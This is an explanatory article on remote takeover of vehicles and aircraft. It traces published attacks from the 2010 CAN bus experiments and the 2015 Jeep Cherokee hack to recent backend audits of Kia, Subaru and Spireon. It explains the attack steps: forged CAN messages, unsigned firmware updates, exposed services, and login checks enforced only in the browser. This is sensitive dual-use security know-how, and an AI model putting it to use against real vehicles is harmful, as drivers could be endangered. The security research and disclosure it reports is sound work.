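# Remote takeover of cars, aircraft and other networked machines, and what it teaches about securing machines controlled by AI

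## How networked machines are controlled, and what counts as a takeover

Remote takeover means making a machine carry out commands its operator did not authorise, without touching the machine at the time of the attack. The machine may be a car, an airliner, a drone, a warehouse robot or a pump in a chemical plant. In each of these, software now sits between the person who gives an order and the part that moves, and some of that software takes input from a network. Anyone who can reach the software and get it to accept a message may be able to move the part.

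Cars are the best-documented case, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. US carmakers began fitting small computers to engines in the late 1970s, largely to meet the California Clean Air Act. A computer that measures the oxygen in the exhaust can correct the fuel mixture while the engine runs. Similar computers spread to the brakes, the transmission, the locks and the radio. Engineers call each one an electronic control unit, or ECU. *Securing Embedded Systems* (Koscher, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on experiments with two 2009 cars of the same model, cites an estimate of 50 to 70 ECUs in a typical luxury saloon of that time. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in the hundreds for today's connected cars.

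These units need each other's data. During a gear change, the transmission unit signals the engine unit to reduce torque, and after a crash, the airbag unit signals for the fuel pump to be shut off. A separate wire for every such pair would be heavy and expensive, so manufacturers connect many units to shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. The German supplier Bosch began designing CAN in 1983. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) notes that lifts, medical devices and robots use it too.

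### An unlock command and a brake command

When an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the app sends a request over the internet to the backend, the manufacturer's servers, which hold the customer accounts. The backend must check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may give this order to this car (authorisation). If both checks succeed, it sends a command over the mobile network to the car's telematics unit, which connects the car to outside networks. The telematics unit verifies the command and puts a message on the car's internal wiring. If the message has to cross from one internal network to another, it goes through a gateway, a computer that filters messages between them. The control unit for the locks receives the message and runs the motors.

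In this chain, only the backend has a record of who owns the car. The message that reaches the lock doesn't identify a person, so every later step depends on the check made at the start. That check is sometimes weak. Wang and colleagues describe apps that tie control commands only to the vehicle identification number. On many cars, a passer-by can read that number through the windscreen. They also report that each car connects to 5.1 cloud platforms on average, so the check may have to work on several platforms.

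A brake command normally starts and ends inside the car, and it can come from the driver's pedal or from software. Stability control slows individual wheels when the car stops following the steering angle, and adaptive cruise control brakes for a slower vehicle ahead. In both cases, one unit sends a message and the brake unit acts on it. *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) describes a Toyota Prius whose collision-prevention system stopped the car when certain CAN messages arrived. Exploiting this required no flaw in the brake unit, because the unit was designed to brake on command.

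Locks and brakes are hard to keep on separate wires, partly because the doors must unlock after the airbags fire, so the locking system needs a link to crash detection. In Koscher's inventory of the 2009 cars, the engine, transmission and brake units were on a high-speed bus, while the radio, the airbag unit and the key fob receiver were on a low-speed one. The body control module, which served as the gateway, and the telematics unit were on both. The brakes therefore shared wiring with a computer that had its own mobile connection. General Motors gave its OnStar telematics service this reach so that it could offer remote diagnosis and remote unlocking and, on some 2009 models, stop a stolen car. Layouts differ between makers, but the telematics unit still tends to connect to both the cellular network and internal networks such as CAN, as Tesla's does according to *Security Analysis of LTE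 Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025).

Some vehicles are designed to take even their brake commands from outside. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) examines a system from the company Vay, in which people at desks with steering wheels and pedals drive a converted Kia e-Niro around Las Vegas. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a paralysed participant used a brain-computer interface to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E from a distance, at no more than 4 mph. The commands went from a telematics node to a controller and then over CAN to the units that move the car. A gateway in a vehicle like this cannot simply refuse motion commands from outside, so the commands themselves have to be checked. Vay fits an in-car safety controller, and *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*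 (2026) describes an on-board controller that can prevent steering inputs likely to cause a collision. Such a check tests whether a command is dangerous, so it would not stop a thief who drove the car away carefully.

### Inside a CAN message

A CAN message starts with an identifier of 11 or 29 bits, which usually indicates the type of content, such as wheel speed. This is followed by a length field, up to eight bytes of data, a 15-bit checksum and a slot in which receivers acknowledge that the message arrived intact. The format has no field for the sender and normally none for the recipient. Every unit on the bus receives every message and uses or ignores it according to its own programming.

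The identifier also determines which message goes first when several units start sending at the same time. Each unit sends its identifier one bit at a time, most significant bit first, and reads the wire as it does so. A 0 overrides a 1 on the wire, so a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and waits. Suppose two units send the identifiers 101 and 110, shortened here to three bits. Both send a 1. Then the first sends a 0 and the second sends a 1, so the second reads a 0 and stops, while the first message continues undamaged. The lowest of the competing identifiers always goes first, so urgent messages get low numbers.

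These checks work well against electrical noise but don't stop forged messages. The checksum catches corrupted bits, but any unit can compute a correct checksum for any content. If a compromised radio transmits the identifier for vehicle speed followed by an invented figure, the speedometer cannot tell that message from a real one. Basic CAN has no message authentication, meaning cryptographic proof of the sender. An attacker still has to contend with the genuine unit, which keeps transmitting. Researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego overcame this by flooding the bus with forged speed readings until the display followed theirs.

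No unit needs to disable the brakes for a long period in normal driving, so no everyday message does this. But workshop equipment sends diagnostic commands over the same bus to test components, read their memory and replace their software. Manufacturers protect the riskier commands with a challenge that the equipment must answer. In the cars in Koscher's study, the answer was 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities, and a unit had to accept one guess every ten seconds. Trying them all takes a little over seven and a half days, and a device on the bus can work on several units at once.

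### An airliner's three networks

Aircraft designers start by dividing onboard systems into separate network domains. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three. The aircraft control domain holds the flight controls, navigation and other avionics. The airline information domain holds crew and maintenance systems, none of which can issue commands that directly control the airplane. The passenger domain holds the entertainment screens and cabin internet, and receives flight data for the moving map through a one-way channel. ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network, Part 5, Network Domain Characteristics and Interconnection* (2005), an industry specification, defines such domains by the services and security they provide and the connections they require. Older airliners had a further safeguard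 in their wiring. ARINC 429, a data link dating from 1977, has no authentication, but it carries data one way from a single intended transmitter, so a receiver cannot send data back over it. Newer aircraft also use two-way networks, which give maintenance crews far more information about the condition of components. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) concludes that the separation between domains "is not absolute": a gateway joins the airline domain to the avionics, one file server supplies data to systems in all three domains, and the pilots' electronic flight bag, a computer for charts and calculations, has links to both the airline and the passenger networks.

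### The three steps of most attacks

Valasek and Miller divide a safety-critical attack on a car into three steps. The attacker first gets in, typically by compromising a unit that processes signals from outside. The attacker then moves to the control network, which may mean tricking the gateway or taking it over. Finally, the attacker sends commands that the brakes, steering or engine will carry out. The difficulty of the second step depends on the car's wiring, and a car with a single bus barely requires it.

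The last step takes work. Manufacturers don't publish their message formats, and Foster and Koscher note that a message that opens the boot of one car may start the wipers of another. Some units also ignore certain messages while the vehicle is moving. But a broadcast network is easy to study, because a researcher can record the traffic while pressing a button, then replay it and see whether the same thing happens.

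Hutzelmann, Banescu and Pretschner, in *A Comprehensive Attack and Defense Model for the Automotive Domain*, generalise the idea to a chain of exploits, each of which gives the attacker a capability that the next one requires. In their hypothetical example, a malicious phone app sends malformed data to the car's Bluetooth interface. A programming error there lets the attacker run code on the head unit (the dashboard computer), which has access to the CAN bus. They conclude that separating the buses adds steps to an attack but does not prevent it as long as the buses remain connected somewhere.

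Two kinds of attack skip most of these steps. The first deceives a sensor. False radar signals could convince a car that a collision is imminent, and it would brake even though its software was intact. The second goes through the backend. An attacker who can issue orders in an owner's name doesn't need to compromise a telematics unit or a gateway, because both will forward the orders as designed. The attacker can do only what the service allows, which for most cars is to control the locks and lights and see the car's location, but includes driving if the car is built to be driven remotely.

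### Levels of outcome and kinds of access

The word "hacked" covers everything from a leaked address to a locked brake, so it helps to grade results.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading data | Learn something from the machine or its account | Following a car's position, listening through its microphone |
| 2. Operating accessories | Work parts that do not move the machine | Unlocking doors, sounding the horn |
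| 3. Interfering with motion | Change how the machine moves, or stop it | Forging parking-assist messages to turn the wheel, cutting the fuel |
| 4. Commanding many machines at once | Give one order to a whole fleet | Sending a command to every car on a manufacturer's backend |

Takeover in the strict sense starts at level 2, because reading data doesn't control the machine, though knowing where a car is parked helps someone who wants to unlock it. Level 3 ranges from a single unwanted jolt of the brakes to full control of steering and speed, and evidence that an attacker can cause the jolt doesn't show that they can take full control. Unlike the other levels, which measure the degree of control, level 4 measures the number of machines affected, so unlocking a million cars in one night would qualify even if nobody could steer any of them.

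Attacks also differ in how close the attacker must get. Early car experiments relied on a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port under the dashboard, which US law has required since 1996. Critics replied that a person with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues accepted this objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* and sorted the remaining routes by what an attacker would need to use them. Physical access can be indirect, through a mechanic's infected computer or a doctored music disc. Short-range radio requires a transmitter within 5 to 300 metres, depending on the channel; Valasek and Miller put the range of a key fob at 5 to 20 metres and that of the chip in an ignition key at about 10 centimetres. A cellular connection has no practical distance limit and lets the attacker target a particular car. Anyone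 with an internet connection can reach a backend.

The kind of access an attack needs largely determines how many vehicles it can reach. A cable reaches one car and a Bluetooth transmitter reaches those nearby, whereas a flaw in a backend may expose every vehicle that connects to it. A 5-watt broadcast radio transmitter, though, can send data to many car radios at once, up to 10 km away. Some attacks combine physical and remote access. Insurers hand out dongles that plug into the diagnostic port and report driving habits over the mobile network. The owner provides the physical access by plugging in the dongle, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can then attack the car by text message.

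### What a demonstration, an incident and a count can prove

A staged demonstration proves that a path exists. The 2015 Jeep Cherokee experiment, which Miller revisits in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, showed that outsiders could reach that vehicle's steering and brakes, but not how many other models were vulnerable or whether any criminal would bother. A field incident proves that an attacker had a motive and succeeded against defences in actual use, but victims may not notice an attack or may not disclose it. GAO states in a second report also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, which is weak evidence that none has happened. A count of flaws shows where people looked and found weaknesses. Wang and colleagues confirmed 649 in China between January 2023 and April 2024, 592 of them from contests on 48 cars, and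 located 37.8% in the cloud platform. Each contest lasted about 15 days, and teams worked for bounties without design documents, so the figures partly reflect the teams' skills and what they could reach in that time. Such a total also gives a flaw that crashes an infotainment screen the same weight as one that lets an attacker unlock a stranger's car through the backend.

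## Experiments in which researchers took control of cars

Public research on taking over cars began in 2010, when the Washington and San Diego team plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port of a family saloon. They forged the speed reading, stopped the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal. They did not name the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), Valasek and Miller wrote that they believed it was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu, but Andy Greenberg reported in WIRED later that year that it was an Impala. Controlling the engine and brakes is level 3 on the scale above, though here it required a cable connection to the car. No simple patch could remove the underlying weakness, which was that basic CAN does not authenticate messages.

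To answer the objection about cut brake lines, the team spent the following year looking for ways in from outside.

### Seven ways into one saloon

For the second study, Checkoway and colleagues used a moderately priced saloon with fewer than 30 control units, one of between 100,000 and 200,000 that the manufacturer had built that year. They already knew which CAN messages worked the locks, brakes and engine, so they wrote a program to send those messages and then tried different ways of getting it into the car. Every flaw they exploited gave them complete control of the car's systems.

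| Route | What the attacker has to do | What the victim notices | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with replacement software | Get the owner to insert it and ignore a prompt | A cryptic message on the display | Medium |
| Disc with a doctored song | Get the owner to play it | A disc that seems faulty | Medium to high |
| Workshop diagnostic tool | Join the workshop's network while the tool is connected to a car | Nothing | Low |
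| Malicious code left in the workshop tool | Join the network once and let the tool infect each car it services | Nothing | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the owner's phone | Get a malicious app onto a phone already paired with the car | Nothing | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, directly | Stay near the car and guess the pairing PIN | Nothing | Low to medium |
| Mobile network | Telephone the car | Nothing | Medium to high |

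Most of these weaknesses were programming mistakes of a kind that desktop software makers had been fixing for years. The media player installed new software from any disc that held a file with a particular name. The carmaker updated the player by a different method, so this one was probably left over in the supplier's code. The song exploited an error in how the player read one audio format. It played perfectly on a PC, but in the car it also made the player send whatever CAN messages the researchers had chosen.

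The Bluetooth program in the telematics unit copied incoming data into memory with a function that doesn't check whether the data fits. The researchers counted more than 20 uses of that function, none of them clearly safe, and the first one they examined let them run their own code. An attacker without access to a paired phone first had to pair a new device by guessing the pairing code. The car answered pairing requests even when nobody had put it into pairing mode, and it allowed eight or nine guesses a minute, so finding the code would take about ten hours on average. The team's three trials took 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours.

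To attack a car from a distance, the researchers called its telematics unit, got past the authentication and overflowed a buffer. They first did this with a laptop, then put the whole attack into an audio file and played it from an iPod into an ordinary telephone. The attack let them track the car, listen to the cabin and send commands over the internet. One infected workshop tool could also pass malicious code to every car that came in for service and to other tools on the same network. The team wrote a program that did this automatically.

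An attacker who compromised the CD player could reach the brakes, because a few control units connect the car's two buses and can be reprogrammed from either one. The researchers had assumed that carmakers separated the buses for security, but people in the industry told them that the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration.

Greenberg reported in WIRED that General Motors took nearly five years to fully protect its OnStar cars against the telephone attack, partly because it had no established way to send new software to the affected units.

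Outsiders could also check little of the two studies' work, because neither named the car or documented the attacks in detail. Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller, with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to change that by publishing their tools and the exact messages they had used for a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They also controlled the steering, which had become possible because newer cars could park themselves and so had steering units that accepted commands over CAN. But their laptop was still plugged into the car, and the industry repeated its objection. Toyota said its concern was attacks from "a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle", and that its systems were robust.

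### The Jeep Cherokee

Valasek and Miller picked their next car to meet that objection. They had compared the wiring of many models and found three with a large number of entry points, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled driving features. One of the three was the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which they could afford. Its head unit, a Harman product called Uconnect, handled the radio, navigation, Wi-Fi and mobile connection, and connected to both of the car's CAN buses.

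The researchers got into the Jeep's head unit through D-Bus, a service that programs on one computer use to call each other's functions. D-Bus often needs no password because normally only software on the same machine can reach it, but on the Jeep it also accepted requests from the network. The researchers soon found a programming error that would have let them run commands on the head unit, but they didn't need it because one of the exposed functions was designed to run any command it received, with full privileges.

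At first they reached this service through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. The head unit generated the hotspot's password from the time on its clock, which made the password much easier to guess than its length suggested. But the hotspot cost $34.99 a month, so few owners were likely to subscribe, and its range was about 32 metres.

The researchers then noticed that the service was also listening on the mobile connection. Sprint, the network operator, did not stop one customer's device from contacting another. The researchers had assumed it would, and had bought several miniature home cell towers on eBay to get round the restriction. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, opened a connection to the Jeep in St Louis. The attacker's computer had to be on Sprint's network, but a laptop tethered to a Sprint phone was enough.

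This gave them control of the head unit but not yet of the car. They could set the fan speed, turn up the volume, put a picture on the screen and disable the radio's knobs. They could also read the Jeep's position without taking over the head unit, because the exposed service gave it to anyone who queried it. All of these actions are level 1 or 2.

The head unit contained two processors. The larger one ran the radio, the apps and the network connections. A smaller microcontroller, the V850, exchanged messages with the CAN buses, and the larger processor couldn't directly send messages of an attacker's choosing. This separation failed because the larger processor could install new firmware on the V850, which didn't require the manufacturer's signature. The researchers reverse-engineered the original firmware, added code that passed their messages on to the buses, and found a way to load the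 altered version remotely.

Next, the researchers had to find out which messages would control the Jeep. Ordinary CAN messages operated the turn signals, locks and rev counter. For the engine, brakes and steering, they relied on diagnostic commands, so they studied mechanics' tools and extracted the secret values that unlock the more dangerous functions.

In July 2015, Greenberg drove the Jeep on a motorway near St Louis while the two men sat at a laptop miles away. They cut the transmission while the Jeep was travelling at about 70 mph. Pressing the accelerator revved the engine but didn't speed up the car, which slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, they disabled the brakes while he was driving slowly in a car park, and the Jeep rolled into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

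The control units imposed these limits. The brake unit accepted the relevant diagnostic command only at low speed, and the steering unit accepted commands from the parking system only under parking conditions. These checks protected a Jeep on the motorway from two of the worst outcomes, but not from an intruder who could imitate or silence other units. In 2016, Miller and Valasek bypassed some of the checks and turned the wheel at speed. They used a laptop plugged into the car, so they showed that an attacker already on the bus could do more, but didn't demonstrate a new way to get in from outside.

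To find out how many vehicles were exposed, they scanned Sprint's network for head units that answered. The replies came from 16 combinations of model and year, from a 2013 Dodge Viper to a 2015 Chrysler 200, including several Ram pickups. For the total, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one scan finds *n*₁ cars, a later scan finds *n*₂, and *m* cars appear in both, the population is roughly

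*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Two scans of 1,000 cars each, with four cars in common, would suggest a total of about 250,000, for example. The method assumes that every car is equally likely to appear in each scan, but rarely driven cars are less likely to appear. The researchers' upper estimate was 471,000 vehicles. That figure counts cars whose head units an attacker could have entered. The researchers had tested the physical effects only on the Jeep, and an attacker would have had to find the right messages for each other model.

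An infected Jeep was itself on Sprint's network, so in principle it could have searched for other vulnerable cars and attacked them. That would have been a route to level 4. Valasek and Miller discussed such a worm but didn't build one.

Sprint blocked the traffic between devices, which stopped the long-distance attack without any change to the cars. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and issued new software, which owners had to install from a USB stick or have a dealer install.

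### Tesla and Nissan

In September 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, broke into a Tesla Model S through the web browser on its central screen. Tesla had a much better reputation for software than Jeep's manufacturer. The attack required the car to join a Wi-Fi network that the researchers controlled and load a web page. From the browser they took over the operating system, then replaced the software of the gateway between the screen and the control networks. Like the Jeep's V850, the gateway did not check where its new software came from.

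The researchers opened the sunroof and unlocked the doors while the car was parked. While it was moving, they folded a mirror, opened the boot and, from 12 miles away, applied the brakes. The demonstration reached level 3 through the brakes but did not include steering or acceleration, so The Nightly's *Can an EV be hacked?* is too broad in saying that researchers took "control of the EV".

Tesla sent a fix to its cars over the air within about ten days and began requiring a cryptographic signature on new firmware. In 2017, Keen Lab broke into a Model X, got past the signature check and again took control of the brakes. Tesla fixed those flaws over the air too. It could update most of its fleet quickly over the same kind of connection the researchers had used to get in, whereas Jeep owners waited for an update on a USB stick.

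In April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf that went further than Keen Lab's. The attacker first had to be near the car to exploit a Bluetooth flaw in its infotainment unit, but could then reach the car from anywhere through the unit's mobile connection. The researchers tracked the car, recorded conversations in the cabin, worked the horn, wipers and door locks, and turned the steering wheel while the car was moving.

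Electrek's *Hackers turn Nissan LEAF into full scale RC car* (2025) reproduces the team's list of flaws, which matches the three steps of an attack. Memory errors let an outsider run code. Poor filtering of traffic between the CAN buses let that code reach the steering. A weakness in how the main chip checks its software at start-up, listed in the public catalogue of flaws since 2017, let the intruder keep access after a restart. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures in detail.

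Electrek believes that virtually any car with electric power steering, electronic throttle control or brake-by-wire is open to hacking. This fairly describes the last step, because those parts move in response to messages, but it leaves out the two earlier steps, which depend on flaws that somebody has to find in each model.

### The BYD Shark 6

In September 2026, the Australian ABC programme Four Corners showed a hacker, Dan Hreszczuk, interfering with a BYD Shark 6 pickup. He listened through the cabin microphones, worked the door locks and altered the audio. He also switched on the wipers and switched off the headlights while someone drove the truck at night. This was not a remote break-in like the Jeep hack, although it looked like one.

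Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) is the researchers' own account of their work, which they describe as a simulation of how someone could abuse a manufacturer's remote access to its cars. They assumed that the attacker already had this access. They had to be in the truck to install their software on the head unit, using a technique that was already public. Only then could they operate it remotely, through their own mobile hotspot. They had removed BYD's SIM card to avoid connecting to the company's servers. To control the lights and wipers, they also had to tap the CAN wiring and attach a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to act as a compromised control unit.

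The demonstration produced two separate results, which the television footage did not distinguish. The researchers reached levels 1 and 2 with software on the head unit. Controlling the headlights and wipers also counts as level 2, even though the effect is frightening at night, but this required a wire splice, much like the cable used in 2010. Fortify Labs did not show that an attacker could reach the CAN bus from the head unit. It also credits BYD with some effective protection, because the head unit's access rules and separate virtual machines kept the researchers from reaching the cameras.

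In its reply, BYD emphasised that the attack relied on physical access to the car. According to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026), the company reproduced the head unit flaw, which let an intruder switch on a developer tool that is normally off. BYD added that an app could not use the microphone or location data until someone accepted a prompt on the screen. *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026), which is openly hostile to the programme, says a normal person wouldn't accept it. But whoever installs the software is sitting in front of the same screen and may be able to accept the prompt themselves. Fortify Labs withheld its method because violent partners often have access to the car, and because the technique also works on poorly secured Android head units from other manufacturers.

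In early October 2026, BYD was still preparing an over-the-air update to close the route to the developer tool. Zurvas reports that the company was also considering whether messages on the truck's internal CAN network needed extra checks.

Research on other cars is relevant to the step that the Shark 6 work left out. *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) summarises experiments on the BYD Qin Plus, the BYD Song Plus and the Lynk&Co 06 Remix, in which Yanbo Xu and colleagues manipulated driver-assistance functions after compromising only the infotainment unit's operating system. An intruder in the infotainment unit of those models can therefore affect more than the radio and the locks without splicing any wires.

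### An anti-theft device that unlocks the car

Some cars have a weakness introduced by equipment that dealers installed. Dealers in Southern California have been fitting new cars with a small anti-theft device, sold under the names KARR and SWDS. They use it to keep track of stock, then offer it to the buyer as a paid extra. The device sits under the dashboard and connects to a phone app over Bluetooth. If the buyer declines it, it stays in the car and remains active.

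Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* that a stranger's phone could command one such system. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18411* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, attributes this to an authentication key that all the affected devices share. Once the researchers had extracted the key, it worked on every car fitted with the system.

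The attacker has to be within about five yards, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. The attacker can then lock and unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the lights and prevent a parked car from starting. The anti-theft device cannot cut the engine of a car that is already running, so this is level 2, though it can strand somebody. A thief would need other tools, such as those locksmiths use, to drive the car away. Targets are easy to find because the devices broadcast radio signals, and hobbyists' public databases of Bluetooth signals record where the devices are.

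The study identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles, and further analysis by the team raised the estimate to 2.2 million. Most came from Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep dealerships. This is far more than the estimated number of exposed Jeeps, but an attacker could have targeted those Jeeps one after another from one location, whereas a thief with the KARR key has to approach each car in person.

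Yu and colleagues told the vendor in January 2025, and it released new firmware for all affected vehicles on 20 July 2026. Owners have to download an app and install the update, which is a weak remedy because many don't know they have the device. Removing the device requires opening the dashboard and cutting wires. The researchers would prefer a design that requires someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect.

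Three of the six aftermarket systems the team examined, DS4, EvoStart and Linkr, had robust security, so using Bluetooth did not make this flaw inevitable. Of the two weak systems besides KARR, Rockledge's was harder to attack, because a thief would have to be nearby while the owner was using it, record the exchange and replay it later.

### Contests, and how researchers choose their targets

Since January 2024, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative has run an annual car-hacking competition in Tokyo called Pwn2Own Automotive. It pays teams for breaking into car equipment through flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Contestants demonstrated 49 such flaws in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 76 in January 2026, when the prizes totaled $1,047,000.

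Most of the targets are chargers and aftermarket entertainment units on a table, and the access varies from a radio link to a USB port. In 2024, the French company Synacktiv took over a Tesla modem and, in a separate entry, broke out of the protected area in which the infotainment system runs programs. In 2026, it took full control of the infotainment system through USB. These entries show that skilled people can reliably complete the first step of an attack on up-to-date equipment. Entrants don't usually attempt the other two steps, so a winning entry tends to have a low level on the scale or none. Vendors get 90 days to produce a fix before the organisers publish the details.

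The totals can't be used as a rate, because contestants choose what to attack and enter only when they have something that works. The experiments on whole cars can't either, because the cars weren't picked at random. Valasek and Miller bought the Jeep because it looked like the easiest to attack of the models they had compared, and they said this didn't make other manufacturers' cars safe. The Four Corners demonstration used a Shark 6 because the researchers' brief called for a BYD. Each result holds for the model tested, with the software it had at the time.

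The closest thing to a survey covers only Bluetooth. In *Bluetooth Security Testing with BlueToolkit* (2025), Zubkov, Sacchetti and colleagues ran up to 44 known attacks on each of 22 cars, built by 14 manufacturers between 2016 and 2023. Of 891 tests, 128 found a vulnerability, or about one in seven, and some newly sold cars used versions of Bluetooth more than ten years old. This is good evidence that poor Bluetooth security is widespread, but many of the attacks only leak data or interrupt a connection, and the researchers did not test whether an intruder could reach the brakes. To estimate how many models would let an outside attacker reach the steering, researchers would have to choose cars at random and attempt all three steps on each. That would take a long time, since the Jeep alone took two experienced researchers most of a year.

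## Audits of carmakers' apps and online services

An attacker who controls the manufacturer's backend can skip the work inside the car that the Jeep attack required, because the car carries out any correctly formed command from its maker. Encrypting or signing the command doesn't help, because it really does come from the manufacturer, whose server should not have sent it.

Auditors of these services therefore tend to be web specialists. They take the phone app apart, watch the requests it sends and search for other sites the same company runs. They may need a car only at the end, to confirm that the doors open.

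### Two checks that can fail

A backend has to check who a user is (authentication) and what that user is allowed to access (authorisation). A hotel clerk who hands over the key to room 212 without asking who the guest is has skipped authentication. If the clerk checks the guest's passport, finds a booking for room 305 and hands over the key to 212 anyway, authentication has worked but authorisation has failed.

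Hyundai and its Genesis brand relied heavily on an owner's registered email address when giving someone access to a car. According to The Record's *Researchers find bugs allowing access, remote control of cars*, the security engineer Sam Curry and several others found a way to bypass the step that verified the address. With it, anyone who knew an owner's email address could operate the locks, engine, horn, headlights and boot of cars made after 2012.

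Reviver, which sells digital number plates, did not stop customers from changing their own accounts' permissions. Curry, Rivera, Buerhaus and colleagues (2023) describe in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* how they registered as ordinary customers and then changed their account's role to one meant for Reviver's staff. With that role, an attacker could have tracked any customer's plate, rewritten its text or marked the car as stolen. A stronger password or a second login step would not have prevented this, because the login was genuine.

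### Sixteen brands and three suppliers

The 2023 audit began with electric scooters. While visiting the University of Maryland in autumn 2022, Curry and some friends started experimenting with the app for the scooters on campus. All the scooters' horns and headlights came on and stayed on for 15 minutes. The friends reported this to the manufacturer, then realised that nearly every car built in the previous five years had similar remote functions. Over the next few months, a group of seven found flaws at 16 car brands.

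| Brands | What the researchers could do | Commands to cars |
|---|---|---|
| Kia, Honda, Acura, Nissan, Infiniti | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop a car, knowing only its identification number | Yes |
| Hyundai, Genesis | The same, knowing only the owner's email address | Yes |
| Porsche | Locate cars, send them commands and retrieve customer details | Yes |
| Ford | Enter customers' accounts and operate their cars | Yes |
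| Mercedes-Benz | Use hundreds of internal applications and run code on several systems | Not shown |
| BMW, Rolls-Royce | Enter any employee's account and read sales documents | Not shown |
| Ferrari | Take over any customer's account | Not shown |
| Jaguar, Land Rover | Read customers' contact details, password hashes and vehicle information | Not shown |
| Toyota | Read finance customers' contact details and loan status | Not shown |

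The group could operate cars from nine of the 16 brands. At the other seven, it obtained data or internal access, and with more work that might have led to control of the cars. Anyone could register on a Mercedes-Benz website where repair shops requested tools, and the site appeared to store new accounts in the same database as employee logins. A repair-shop account therefore gave access to the company's private code repository, which included instructions for building software that communicates with customers' cars. When the researchers reported this, the company seemed to misunderstand its importance and asked them to demonstrate more. BMW's system for generating one-time password-reset codes would give an outsider an employee's code on request.

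The largest exposure was at Spireon, a supplier that sells tracking devices to lenders, fleet operators and private owners. It had 15.5 million devices in service, mostly in vehicles. Its old administration site put visitors' input directly into a database query, so a specially written username could remove the password check. As administrators, the researchers could locate any device and, on some vehicles, disable the starter. To demonstrate their access, they sent themselves an invitation to manage a fleet chosen at random, which belonged to a US police department.

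The administration site could also change the server from which each device fetched its software. Curry and colleagues point out that an attacker could have used this to install altered firmware on the devices, though they didn't try it. With altered firmware, an attacker would no longer have been limited to the commands that Spireon offered.

The published list leaves out flaws that companies had not yet repaired. Curry told The Record, in *Ferrari, BMW, Rolls Royce, Porsche and more fix vulnerabilities*, that the group held back some findings from its first disclosures in 2022 because they were still unfixed. An audit of this kind also lacks a total against which to measure its findings. It can show that nine brands had serious weaknesses that winter, but not that the brands missing from the table were any safer.

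### Websites for dealers and employees

Dealers and support staff, as well as owners, can send commands to a carmaker's cars. Dealers assign new cars to buyers, and support staff help customers who have locked themselves out. Their tools need more power than a customer's app and often get less scrutiny.

Kia's dealers use a website to register a newly sold car to its buyer. In June 2024, Curry and other researchers found that anyone could open an account there, because the site accepted the same kind of registration request as Kia's site for owners. Kia's login system worked, but nothing checked that the person logging in was a dealer, so the new account had a dealer's powers. *Hacking Kia* (2024) explains that an attacker could use the account to look up a car by its identification number and retrieve the owner's name, phone number and email address. The attacker could then demote the owner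 to a secondary user, become the primary one, and send the car commands in the normal way. A number plate was enough to start with, because a third-party service converts plates into identification numbers. The whole process took about 30 seconds.

The researchers wrote that this worked on "pretty much any Kia vehicle made after 2013", but their list of models shows that access was more limited on many of them. An attacker could unlock the doors and start the engine of almost every model from 2022 onwards, whether or not the owner had an active subscription, and could also get camera images from some. On many models from 2018 and 2019, an attacker could get at most the location, and on others nothing.

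Curry tested Subaru's customer app with his mother's 2023 Impreza but could not get past the app's authorisation checks (*Hacking Subaru*, 2025). He and Shubham Shah then looked for systems that employees used, and found the administration site for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. The site let a visitor reset an employee's password without proving control of that employee's email account, and the pair worked out a valid address from names on LinkedIn. After login, the site asked for a second proof of identity, but enforced this only with a panel drawn over the page in the browser. When the researchers removed the panel, the server still answered every request.

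The account gave them access to nearly every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could find a car from the owner's surname and postcode, add themselves as an authorised user and unlock it. They did this to a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. They could also see where a car had been over the past year, to within five metres. The Impreza's history contained about 1,600 locations. Seeing a car's location history is only level 1 on the scale of outcomes, but for someone hiding from a violent partner it may matter more than whether a stranger can unlock the car.

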